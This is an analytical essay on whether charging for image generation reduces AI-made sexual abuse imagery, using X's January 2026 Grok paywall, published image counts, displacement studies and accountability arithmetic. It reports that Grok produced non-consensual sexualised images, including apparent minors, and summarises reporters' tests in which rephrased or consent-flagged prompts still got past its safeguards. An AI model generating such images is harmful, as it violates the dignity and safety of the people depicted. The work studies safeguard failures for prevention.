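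A provider that already sells a paid plan can roughly estimate whom a price will turn away before it closes the free plan. It can compare how often free users whose pictures were flagged for content abuse later subscribed with how often other free users did. If 4% of flagged users upgraded and only 2% of the others did, abusers are probably more willing to pay and will make up a larger share of users once free access ends. These rates understate how many people would pay if free access ended, because these users could still use the free plan. They also leave out abusers whom the filters missed and those who had already lost their accounts.

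A trial would give better evidence. The provider could start charging randomly chosen free users a few weeks before the rest, then compare flagged pictures per original user in the two groups, counting those who left as having made none. Some abusers in the charged group would open new free accounts, which would make the fee look more effective than it was unless the provider could link the new accounts to the old ones. Even so, the provider would learn roughly what fraction of its abusers pay, which the whole calculation depends on and which it would otherwise have to guess.

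## Measuring the effect: Grok on X in January 2026

X ran no trial of this kind before it ended free image requests to the Grok account. It applied the new rule to everyone at about the same time, during a scandal, and a few days later it also changed what Grok would draw. But the account posted its pictures publicly, and several outside groups counted them. There seems to be more public evidence about the effect of this paywall than about any other that a company introduced in response to content abuse.

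### What X changed, and when

At first, users could request images from the Grok account for free, within daily limits, according to Bloomberg Government. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and the altered photo would appear publicly underneath. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that such requests multiplied during December 2025.

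Sexualized images made with Grok became far more common at the end of December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the increase to 29 December, shortly after Musk announced that users could edit any image on X with one click. A New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), dates it to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

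CNN (2026) dated the start of the paywall to between Thursday 8 and Friday 9 January, and other accounts give one date or the other. From then on, non-subscribers who asked the Grok account for a picture got a message that the feature was "currently limited to paying subscribers", with a link to subscribe. The limit covered only requests to the account, so free users could still generate images in other ways.

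On Wednesday 14 January X announced an output safeguard while keeping the paywall in place. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for premium subscribers. According to DW, X also said it would stop all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such pictures are illegal.

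X's announcements only roughly indicate when its software changed. Matthews (2026) reported in the Washington Times that on the afternoon of 15 January free users could still alter photos with X's edit button. X wrote on the 14th that it had already "implemented technological measures", so the safeguard may have started a little earlier.

According to the official dates, the paywall was the only new restriction from 9 to 13 January. Its effect could be measured separately only during those five days, but nearly all the published counts end just before them.

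### Counting the pictures

Conger and colleagues got their totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days from 22 to 30 December. In the next nine days, up to 8 January, it posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many.

The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of these images from 1 to 7 January. One model picked out images of women, the other judged whether an image was sexual, and people then checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were probably sexualised images of women, which would be about 1.8 million over the nine days. The reporters call this a conservative estimate.

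The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that it says Grok made for X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualised images of people. If the same share held for all 4.6 million, Grok made about 3 million such images, or 190 a minute.

With a sample this large, chance could shift the estimate by only about 30,000 either way, but mistakes by the AI tool could shift it by more. The Center reports that the tool has an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are sexualised) and recall (the share of sexualised images that the tool flags). If both were 95%, the false alarms and misses would cancel out. But precision of 92% and recall of 98% would also give a score of about 95%, and the true number would then be closer to 2.8 million.

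The Center's figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images in the sample that seemed to show children, and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Reviewers counted only people who were clearly under 18, so the figure probably leaves out some older teenagers.

The gap between 41% and 65% comes largely from what each group counted. The Times counted only women, while the Center also counted men and children and treated anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* puts the Center's estimate for women at almost two million, close to the Times's 1.8 million.

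Neither figure is a count of non-consensual intimate imagery. The Center did not look at the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell whether the person in a picture had agreed to it, or whether the original was already sexualised. Some people asked for pictures of themselves, as Musk did.

The best evidence on consent is indirect. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), an earlier AI Forensics study of the account, draws on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok was replying to someone else's post. These figures include ordinary questions as well as image requests, and the author of a post is not always the person in its photo. Still, they suggest that people rarely used Grok on their own pictures.

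Bouchaud also collected 20,000 of the account's images from the same eight days and used a Google model to describe each one. The model classed 53% as showing someone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. The images came from 8,500 users, an average of between two and three each. The real average must be higher, since the sample was only part of what the account posted, but the abuse was clearly spread across many people rather than a few obsessive ones. Many of these users may have been the casual abusers whom a price is most likely to deter.

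A fourth count covers a single day in the week of the paywall. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, found that Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 161,000 a day, well below the Center's average of 273,000. But Oh's figure for the sexualised share of Grok's images, 85% according to Nolan, is the highest of the four.

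Four counts of the same account within a fortnight put the share anywhere from 41% to 85%. Using the Times's figure for the days before the paywall and Oh's for the days after would make it look as if the paywall had doubled the share. A before-and-after comparison needs the same definition for both periods, and only AI Forensics seems to have published such a comparison.

### The most that the paywall could have removed

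AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the Grok account's images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. Verified accounts carry a blue tick, which X sells as part of a subscription. The second figure confirms that the paywall kept non-payers from making images through the Grok account, but it doesn't measure how many images paying users made.

The first figure is more useful because it can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on the paywall's effect. During the surge, Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, or about 489,000 a day. If verified users made 22% of those, they made about 108,000 a day and everyone else made about 381,000. If every non-payer had stopped instead of subscribing, and existing subscribers had behaved as before, the daily total would have fallen to 108,000. The paywall alone could therefore have removed at most 78% of the volume,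 and less if some free users subscribed.

The remaining 108,000 images a day would still be three times the average for all users before the surge, which was about 35,000. That average includes the start of the rise. The Center's total, which begins on 29 December, is about 0.2 million higher than the Times's, which begins on 31 December. If the two totals are comparable, Grok posted roughly 100,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December, and only about 15,000 a day in the week before. Subscribers who kept up their surge habits would then have made seven times as many images a day as all users did in that week.

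Nolan quotes Ashley St Clair, whose photos Grok users had altered, as saying that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. A rule that lets verified users continue would not have stopped those accounts.

The limit of 78% depends on several things that nobody outside X knows. One is whether the share of verified users stayed at 22% throughout the surge. AI Forensics' main sample ends on 1 January, and most of the 4.4 million images came later. Newcomers drawn in by the publicity may have been less likely to subscribe than earlier users, which would have lowered that share. The table shows how the result changes.

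| Verified users' share of images in the surge | Their images per day | Most the paywall could remove | Their images compared with everyone's before the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 73,000 | 85% | 2 times |
| 22% | 108,000 | 78% | 3 times |
| 30% | 147,000 | 70% | 4 times |

Verified users also differ slightly from paying users, because X has given some popular accounts the tick for free and has sold a cheaper subscription without it. Both groups are probably small compared with ordinary subscribers, so they are unlikely to change the result much.

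The calculation also covers all images, including harmless ones. The paywall could have removed more than 78% of the abuse if a larger share of free users' images than subscribers' images was sexualised, and would have removed less if that share was smaller. AI Forensics did not publish the sexualised share for each group.

The number of new subscriptions is also unknown. Virginia's attorney general, who sued X and its parent company in November 2026, alleges that the paywall raised X's mobile in-app revenue by 18% in a single day, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). Even if the increase came from abusers buying access, they were probably few compared with existing subscribers. If most subscribers pay monthly, an ordinary day's revenue comes from about a thirtieth of them. An extra 18% on one day would then mean about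 0.6% more subscribers, and five such days about 3%.

A small group of newcomers could still matter if they had subscribed to make images. If those 3% each made ten times as many images as the average subscriber, they would add about 32,000 a day, and the most the paywall could have removed would drop from 78% to about 71%. This estimate leaves out anyone who subscribed through X's website.

Interest may also have been fading before the paywall. Peryton Intelligence, an online analysis firm, found that requests peaked on 2 January at nearly 200,000, according to Firstpost's *Report reveals Grok AI created 3 million sexualised images* (2026). Its count evidently covers only some kinds of request, since Grok was posting more than twice as many images on an average day. But if the peak came a week before the paywall, some of the later fall would have happened anyway, because crazes usually pass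 whatever a company does.

Conger and colleagues state that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, but they don't say by how much. No published total seems to cover 9 to 13 January, so the calculation shows how large the paywall's effect could have been, and the real effect is unknown.

### Two measures, one result

AI Forensics also found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in its first sample to below 10% by 13–14 January.

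The paywall could have caused this only if subscribers had already been making very different pictures from everyone else. If fewer than 10% of verified users' images showed minimal attire before the limit, the share among free users would have had to be at least 65%, more than six times as high, for the overall figure to reach 53%. This is possible, but no published evidence suggests it, and St Clair's account of verified harassers suggests otherwise.

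More likely, Grok had begun to refuse such requests from subscribers. AI Forensics also concluded that X had put some safeguards in place. Subscribers may also have become more careful. Newspapers were writing about these pictures every day, several governments had opened investigations, and Musk had warned on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

The share of sexualised images can fall while their number stays the same. If Grok posted 100 images, 50 of them sexualised, and later posted 500, again with 50 sexualised, the share would drop from 50% to 10%. In January the total number of images also fell, according to the Times, so the number of sexualised images must have fallen proportionally more than the share did, at least compared with the height of the surge.

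If the 53% share held for the whole surge, Grok would have produced roughly 259,000 minimal-attire images a day (53% of 489,000). Afterwards, with only subscribers left and a share of 10%, it would have produced about 11,000 a day, a fall of 96% but still seven or eight every minute.

The paywall's estimated share of the fall depends on which measure is counted first. If the paywall is counted first, it removes about 202,000 images a day, and the safeguard then removes 46,000 of the remaining 57,000. If the safeguard is counted first, it removes about 210,000, and the paywall then removes only 38,000. Either measure alone would have stopped most of these images, so adding the other made a much smaller difference. X introduced the paywall first, but that does not make 202,000 the right figure for deciding whether to have a paywall at all, because adding a paywall to a working safeguard would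 have removed only about 38,000 images a day.

The measurement may also overstate the safeguard's effect. After X's announcement, the Grok account mostly stopped putting women in bikinis but still made pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, according to Conger and colleagues. A classifier that detects underwear and bikinis could miss some of these pictures, which the women shown might find just as humiliating.

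Both measures applied only to new pictures, so existing images that the new rules would have blocked could stay up. On 15 January, about a week after the paywall began, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still publicly viewable on X.

### What later tests found

Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, tested Grok's safeguards for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They gave Grok photos of themselves and each other fully clothed, claimed that the photos showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions.

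The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a version of the same story, reports that Grok produced a sexualised image for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said that the picture would be used to degrade them. One reporter wrote that a colleague was sensitive about his body because he had been abused as a child, and Grok still made the pictures.

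The reporters tried again on 27 and 28 January, after asking X and xAI for comment, and got sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts (67%). With so few prompts, the drop could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time. An output safeguard that stops such images was therefore feasible in January 2026, for both subscribers and free users.

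The Reuters and AI Forensics results seem to conflict because they measured different things. AI Forensics sampled images from the public account, whatever users had asked for, and found that fewer than 10% showed minimal attire. The Reuters reporters made only abusive requests and sent them to the Grok chatbot. They agreed that the public account was no longer producing sexualised images on the same scale. In late January, a person determined to get a sexualised image could still usually get one, but far fewer appeared in public replies on X.

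The safeguards apparently still had gaps ten months later. According to Virginia's complaint, state investigators tested Grok shortly before the state sued in November 2026. It still turned ordinary photos of real people into sexualised images, with no question about whether those people had consented, and when it blocked a request, it showed which words had triggered its filters. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, and a test shows what Grok can be made to do rather than how often users make it do so.

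### The records that would settle it

X could answer most of these questions from its own records. For each image, it would need to know when it was made, which account was used, when the account's owner started paying, and whether it was a sexualised picture of a real person.

People who already subscribed before 8 January would make a good comparison group. The paywall did not restrict them, so any change in their output over the next five days must have had other causes, such as fading interest, bad publicity or a safeguard that X had switched on early. Suppose their output fell by about 30%, from 108,000 images a day to 75,000. Without a paywall, free users' output would probably have fallen by a similar proportion, from 381,000 to about 267,000. If the free users who subscribed after the paywall began made 20,000 images a day, the paywall removed about 247,000 a day, rather than the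 361,000 that a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

The same records would show what fraction of the free users who made abusive images later subscribed, and how many abusive images each subscriber in that group went on to make. The safeguard's effect would appear separately, as a drop in subscribers' sexualised images at the hour when X switched it on.

Outsiders would have to use a cruder method. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines how an American law against such images and the closure of a large deepfake site affected three other websites. It uses the amount of other material on those sites to estimate how much deepfake pornography they would have carried without either event, a technique called synthetic control. A fall in both kinds of material probably has a general cause, such as fewer visitors, while a fall in deepfakes alone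 is more likely to be due to the law or the closure.

On X, text questions to the Grok account could serve as the comparison. X's new message to non-subscribers mentioned only images, and Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of posts mentioning Grok were image requests, which leaves a large number of other posts. A researcher could measure how closely image requests and text questions rose and fell together in earlier months, then check whether image requests dropped further after 8 January. The comparison would be imperfect because some people who came for the images probably asked questions too, and would have stopped doing both.

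Even this requires a reliable collection of posts, which X has made difficult. Musk's company sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how the group had collected data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which was studying AI-generated sexual images on the platform. The internal records should still exist, because the European Commission has ordered X to keep its documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026.

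## Checking where the abuse goes next

Someone who asks the Grok account for a fake nude and gets a link to a subscription page can pay, give up or make the picture another way. Counts of the account's public images don't show how many people did each. If many made the picture another way, the paywall prevented less abuse than the fall in public images suggests. This movement of abuse from a closed route to an open one is called displacement.

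An abuser's shortest move is to another feature of the same service, such as from asking a chatbot for a picture to pressing an edit button. They can also switch to another of the company's products, such as a separate app built on the same model, or leave the company for a rival's generator, a nudification service or a model on their own computer. A company can monitor and close its own features and apps, so it has little excuse for letting abuse move between them, but it can do much less about people who leave.

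### The routes X left open

The paywall covered only requests to the Grok account. Gold (2026), in *After ‘digital undressing’ criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok limits some image generation*, reported for CNN on 9 January that an "edit image" button on pictures posted to X still let any user alter them with Grok. On a phone, pressing and holding a picture opened the same editor, according to Thubron (2026), in *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people*. A free user whom the Grok account had just refused could still edit the photo this way.

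Reporters at the technology magazine WIRED tried free accounts on the same day. Grok made no pictures for them on X, but it still made them on its own app and website. Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher at AI Forensics, told the magazine about making a sexually explicit video from an unverified account "without any restriction".

X announced its output safeguard on 14 January, but Matthews noted that the announcement did not mention the separate Grok website. Thubron reports that even afterwards, journalists at The Verge could undress real women in photos in Britain, where X had promised to block such pictures. They used free accounts on both X and Grok, and often only had to rephrase the request.

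The American broadcaster PBS reported that week that the standalone Grok Imagine app was still generating explicit images. Diciu, a reporter for the British radio station LBC, said that Guardian journalists had turned photos of fully clothed women into clips of them stripping to bikinis and found that they could post the results on X. Material made outside the paywall could therefore still end up on X.

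The edit button on X still worked for free users on 15 January. X may have closed it to them later, but nobody seems to have reported the date. CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury* reports that around 20 March, users began to complain that Grok Imagine was demanding a subscription even from new accounts. People could therefore make images for free in Grok's own app for about ten weeks after the paywall began. Some Reddit users guessed that deepfakes and lawsuits had forced the change, but LatestLY attributed it to growth in users, so xAI may not have been trying to stop displacement.

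Sexualised images continued to appear after that. In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public Grok Imagine links and found that dozens led to sexualised pictures or videos, some showing people who had not consented, according to Social Media Today. Users had shared some of these links on X in the previous few days. Famous women were among the people shown, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Earlier in the year, NBC News had found dozens of such images posted publicly on X within a month, NewsX reports. Since xAI had ended most free access nearly three months before WIRED's review, subscribers probably made most of the newer items, but a link shared in June may lead to a picture made in February, before that change.

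### From public replies to private pictures

The Grok account replied in public, underneath the original photo, so the person in the photo could find the resulting image, report it and object. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who responded to a sexualised image of herself on 5 January with "Immediately delete this". On Grok's app and website, people made sexual images in private, where neither the people shown nor outside researchers could normally see them.

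A fall in public images may therefore overstate the fall in harm. Suppose the account's output of abusive images drops by 200,000 a day, but the people it turned away make 50,000 a day in the app instead. Outside researchers would report a drop of 200,000 a day, when the actual drop was 150,000.

The harm also depends on what happens to those 50,000 pictures. A picture that never leaves its maker's phone probably does less damage than one posted as a public reply, while one shared in a school group chat may do more, because everyone who sees it knows the victim.

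The private material that researchers did see was more explicit. On 19 January, according to Euronews (2026), AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations between users and Grok. The overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, whereas the worst of the account's images on X mostly showed people in underwear or swimwear. Some of the material seemed to show minors, and AI Forensics reported it to the French authorities. The group's brief does not explain how it chose the conversations. Outsiders can normally see a chatbot conversation only if the user has created a share link, so these 2,000 may not be typical of what people did in the app.

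They are also poor evidence of displacement. WIRED and AI Forensics had already reported on pornographic material from Grok's website on 7 January, before the paywall, and xAI had offered a "spicy" mode for adult content since August 2025. Many of the people who made this material may never have used the Grok account for it. Only xAI can count the app's abusive images before and after 9 January, which would be necessary to show that abuse moved.

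The Reuters tests in January don't settle the question, because they measured which requests the Grok chatbot would accept, not how many people used it. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results in detail but doesn't specify whether the reporters had free or paid accounts.

Still, a free user whom the Grok account turned away could use the same company's website, which was more permissive and also free. According to Bouchaud, the website could produce nudity "in ways that Grok on X cannot". If X wanted to reduce the number of abusive pictures, rather than the number in public view, leaving the website free to use was a serious mistake.

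### What happened when a deepfake site shut down

People who leave a company's products are much harder to follow, and nobody seems to have tracked those whom X turned away. The closest evidence comes from the closure of MrDeepfakes, a large website for sexual deepfakes. The site itself resulted from an earlier ban, opening about a week after Reddit closed r/deepfakes, a forum with more than 90,000 subscribers, in February 2018. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that many of the forum's members moved to MrDeepfakes.

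On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them promptly when notified. A week later the website MrDeepfakes shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, examines what happened next on three other websites. The two events were too close together for their effects to be separated, so the study treats them as one.

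The three sites were the anonymous forum 4chan and two pornographic sites, which Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. On 4chan, the researchers looked at a board where people request explicit material. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake, often of a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate. The researchers counted new posts each week from November 2024 to September 2025. On Websites A and B, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months.

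To estimate what would have happened without the law and the shutdown, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used other sections of the same site, which carried ordinary pornography that neither event should have affected much. No single section behaved just like the deepfake section, so they combined several into a mixture called a synthetic control, for example half of one section's posts plus 30% of a second's and 20% of a third's. A computer chose the proportions so that the mixture tracked the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. If the synthetic control predicts 1,000 posts in a later week and the deepfake section has 1,400, the estimated effect is 400 extra posts.

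The gap could still be due to chance, since any two series drift apart eventually. To check, the researchers repeated the procedure for every other section, treating each in turn as the affected one. They then ranked the sections by how far each diverged from its own mixture after the event, relative to how far it had diverged before. If the deepfake section ranked first of 27, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037. This is the chance that it would rank first if the event had no effect and every section were equally likely to rank first.

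| Site and section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly gap from the synthetic control | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
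| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

The 4chan result misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but with only ten boards to compare, the lowest possible p-value was 0.100. As a share of each section's average weekly posts over the whole study, the increase was about a third on 4chan, about half on Website A and just over a tenth in Website B's AI-generated section. Only Website B's celebrity posts fell, and that could easily be chance.

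Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved deepfake activity between sites instead of suppressing it. Their results show that deepfakes did not decline on these sites in the five months after the event, but it is less clear that the extra posts came from MrDeepfakes. According to the study, MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. Even if every MrDeepfakes contributor had moved to Website A and kept posting at the old average rate, most of the increase would need another explanation.

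The timing on Website A is also hard to interpret. Its deepfake section began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. When the researchers moved the start date back to 16 March, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the average gap in posts rose slightly, to 763 a week. Users may have been anticipating new rules, or something else may have been drawing them in. 4chan is hard to interpret for a different reason. It was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back only three days before the vote.

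On Website B, posts labeled "AI-generated" rose, while posts labeled "Fakes", for pictures altered to look like someone else, followed their expected trend. The rise does not necessarily mean more pictures of real people, since an AI-generated picture may show an invented person. AI pornography may also simply have been growing faster than other kinds, and comparing it with a mixture of ordinary pornography cannot correct for that. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that users may also have changed the labels they chose.

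An older case is consistent with their conclusion. Two large sex-advertising sites closed in 2018 after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. The study cites Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022), who found that commercial sex advertisements increased significantly within months, along with visits to sites outside American jurisdiction.

Shutting down a site is only partly comparable to adding a paywall. MrDeepfakes was mainly a place to share deepfakes and learn how to make them, so its closure did not take away anyone's tools. A paywall limits who can use a tool, but people can pay to keep using it, an option MrDeepfakes users did not have. MrDeepfakes users had also gone looking for a specialist site and probably knew of others, whereas many Grok users came across the feature while reading posts on X. We should therefore expect a smaller share of Grok users to move elsewhere, although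 we cannot estimate how much smaller from the study.

### Models that no company controls

Some people who leave will use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. It runs on the user's own computer, so no company can see the requests, ban the user or start charging. Users can also train it further on their own material. Ding and colleagues report that people have made tens of thousands of variants of such models for intimate images, mostly of women.

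In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) measured which AI models people use on the same 4chan request board. They collected 3,661 discussion threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026 and identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people. Using detection software to estimate which model had made each one, they attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, all open-weight models.

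These shares leave out 2,363 pictures in which someone had edited a real photo to remove the person's clothes, because the software could not reliably trace them. Such edits are the closest match to what people did with Grok, so we cannot tell from the study which tools Grok users would switch to.

Removing models from circulation does not work well either. Cui and colleagues found 1,451 explicit variants that users had shared on the board, nearly all through a single archive. Model-hosting sites had deleted 63% of them at least once, and all were still available to download.

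People without the skill or hardware for this can use nudification services, which need only a photo. Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as 6 cents a picture. That is far less than a month of the cheapest Grok plan, so charging for Grok on X may lead someone who wants a single picture to use a tool built for abuse instead. They may find one through X itself. Marsh describes accounts there that exist to promote such services, one of which asks readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

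People who know about specialist tools also turn to mainstream ones when those are easier to use. Ding and colleagues report that Telegram groups have formed around making these images with Grok, and Cui and colleagues found links to Grok and Meta AI among the tools that 4chan users shared. This suggests that Grok added to the abuse instead of only replacing other tools. If so, restricting Grok should prevent some of the abuse.

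### Why some abusers may simply stop

Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that earlier nudification tools never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform". On X, the victim's photo, the tool and the audience were in one place. A user who switches to another tool has to find it, trust it with a photo and perhaps a payment, and then post the result. These steps are easy, but someone acting on impulse may not bother with them.

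The difference in scale supports Ahmed. MrDeepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues, while Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The numbers are not directly comparable, because a video takes more effort than a picture and many of Grok's pictures were milder. But specialist sites had existed for years without attracting nearly as many pictures. Most people who used Grok this way had probably never used a specialist tool, and it is hard to see why they would all start using one when X began charging.

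A rough check against the 4chan data shows that displaced users did not move there in large numbers. Cui and colleagues found about 590 AI-made sexual images and videos a day on the board in early 2026, shortly after X introduced its paywall and safeguard. At the height of the surge, Grok had been posting roughly 259,000 images a day of people in minimal attire. If 1% of that output had moved to the board, it would have added about 2,600 items a day, more than four times the total found there.

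They would have had trouble getting what they wanted there. Cui and colleagues matched only 22.6% of requests to a response. The true rate is probably higher, because their software had to recognise the same face in both pictures, but most requesters apparently got nothing. Unlike on Grok, supply there depended heavily on a few people, with 61 regular posters responsible for about a fifth of the material.

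This check has two large gaps. It misses pictures that people made at home or through a nudification service and never posted on the board. Grok's own app also stayed free throughout those six weeks, so abusers whom X turned away had little reason to look further. Although the check is good evidence against a mass migration to 4chan, it is only weak evidence against migration in general.

Research on bans is similarly mixed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017), who studied a ban at Reddit, and Jhaver and colleagues (2021), who studied Twitter, as evidence that some bans reduce activity and toxicity on the platform that imposes them. They also cite studies in which people carried on elsewhere, often in less visible places. A drop in activity on the original platform could mean that people stopped or that they moved, though some are likely to give up at each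 move.

The paywall may have reduced abuse on X somewhat. Emma Pickering of Refuge, a British charity against domestic abuse, called it "the monetization of abuse" but accepted that it might "marginally reduce volume", WIRED reported. EUobserver, a news site covering the European Union, noticed an apparent decline in sexualised replies on the first day.

Most likely, many casual users stopped, some switched to the free Grok routes, and a smaller, more determined group paid or went to specialist tools. The relative sizes of these groups are unknown, but they matter to a company deciding what to close next, because closing its own free routes affects only the people who switched to them.

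### What a provider should track

A provider needs to count abusive images before the change, using the same definition and detection tool as in later counts. The count should cover every feature and product that can make the same kind of picture, including those where pictures stay private. Scanning private pictures intrudes on users' privacy, but the provider can limit this by keeping weekly totals instead of the pictures. If abusive images fall by 10,000 a day on the closed route and rise by 3,000 a day in the company's other features and products, the net fall is 7,000 a day and the displacement rate is 30%.

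Totals can rise for other reasons, such as a new version of the model, so the provider should also track individual accounts. Suppose that 1,000 free accounts made abusive pictures in the month before the change. Afterwards, 60 of them subscribe and continue, 240 make abusive pictures in the company's other app, and 700 make none on any of its products. Closing that other app to non-payers could then affect the 240. At most 700 have stopped, since some of them will have gone to another company or opened new accounts. For this comparison, the provider has to link each person's accounts across its products, for example through a shared login or device. X and Grok belong to the same group, so this should have been possible for many users.

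If a company also runs a social network and its image generator puts an invisible mark in every picture, it can tell whether a sexualised image uploaded to the network came from its own app or from another tool. If the share of these images with its mark falls while the total holds steady, that would suggest that abusers have changed tools. The company can also track the number of posts advertising nudification services, and victims' reports are useful if the company asks victims where the picture seems to have come from.

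To measure activity on other websites, the provider could pay independent researchers to repeat the synthetic-control method, using the start of its paywall as the event. They should collect data from well before the announcement, because Website A's increase began weeks before the event that was supposed to explain it, and continue for several months afterward. On Website B, posts with the "AI-generated" label fell slightly until mid-June 2025 and then rose sharply, so a count that ended after six weeks would have shown only the slight fall.

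## Testing whether paying users can be held to account

A paywall that deters few abusers might still be useful if it made the rest traceable. X made this argument on 14 January 2026, when it announced its output safeguard and repeated that only subscribers could request images from the Grok account. It wrote that restricting requests to subscribers would help ensure that people who abused the account to break the law or X's rules "can be held accountable", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down*.

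Journalists had interpreted the paywall similarly. Figueiredo (2026) pointed out in *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users* that only people who gave full account and payment details would now have access. TechSpot reported the presumption that subscribers would behave because X could identify them, and DW said the purpose was to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. But Nolan noted that it was unclear how X would carry out Musk's earlier threat of consequences for people who made illegal content with Grok.

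X had left free routes open, which weakened this argument from the start. Anyone worried about being traced could use those routes instead of paying, so X mostly collected payment details from users who didn't have that worry.

### From a payment to a penalty

Four things have to happen before a paying user is penalized for abuse. The payment has to identify a real person, the provider's records have to connect the abusive picture to that person's account, someone has to notice the abuse, and the provider or the police have to act on it. The chance that all four happen is the product of their probabilities, each calculated on the condition that the earlier steps have succeeded.

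As an invented example, suppose the provider's records are perfect and the payment identifies the right person 90% of the time. Someone notices one abusive picture in ten, and one noticed picture in twenty leads to a penalty, such as prosecution, for the person who made it. The chance of a penalty for any one abusive picture is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0045, or about one in 220.

| Situation | Right person | Someone notices | Penalty follows | Overall chance |
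|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free accounts, half of them traceable | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25% |
| Paid accounts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45% |
| Paid accounts with perfect identification | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Paid accounts, better detection | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.25% |
| Paid accounts, better detection and enforcement | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5% |

In this example, charging nearly doubles the chance of a penalty, but that chance is very low to begin with. Even an identity check that never failed would add only 0.05 percentage points. Better detection raises the chance far more, because the detection rate starts much lower than the identity check's success rate.

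The odds of a penalty are higher for someone who makes many pictures. If the provider has a separate chance of catching each one, a subscriber who makes 100 abusive pictures faces about a 35% chance of a penalty. So we should expect providers to catch prolific abusers sometimes, but almost never someone who makes a single fake nude.

Deterrence depends on what people believe about these odds. Someone who wrongly thinks X knows who they are may behave, at least for a while. That belief is harder to keep up if nobody ever hears of a subscriber getting into trouble.

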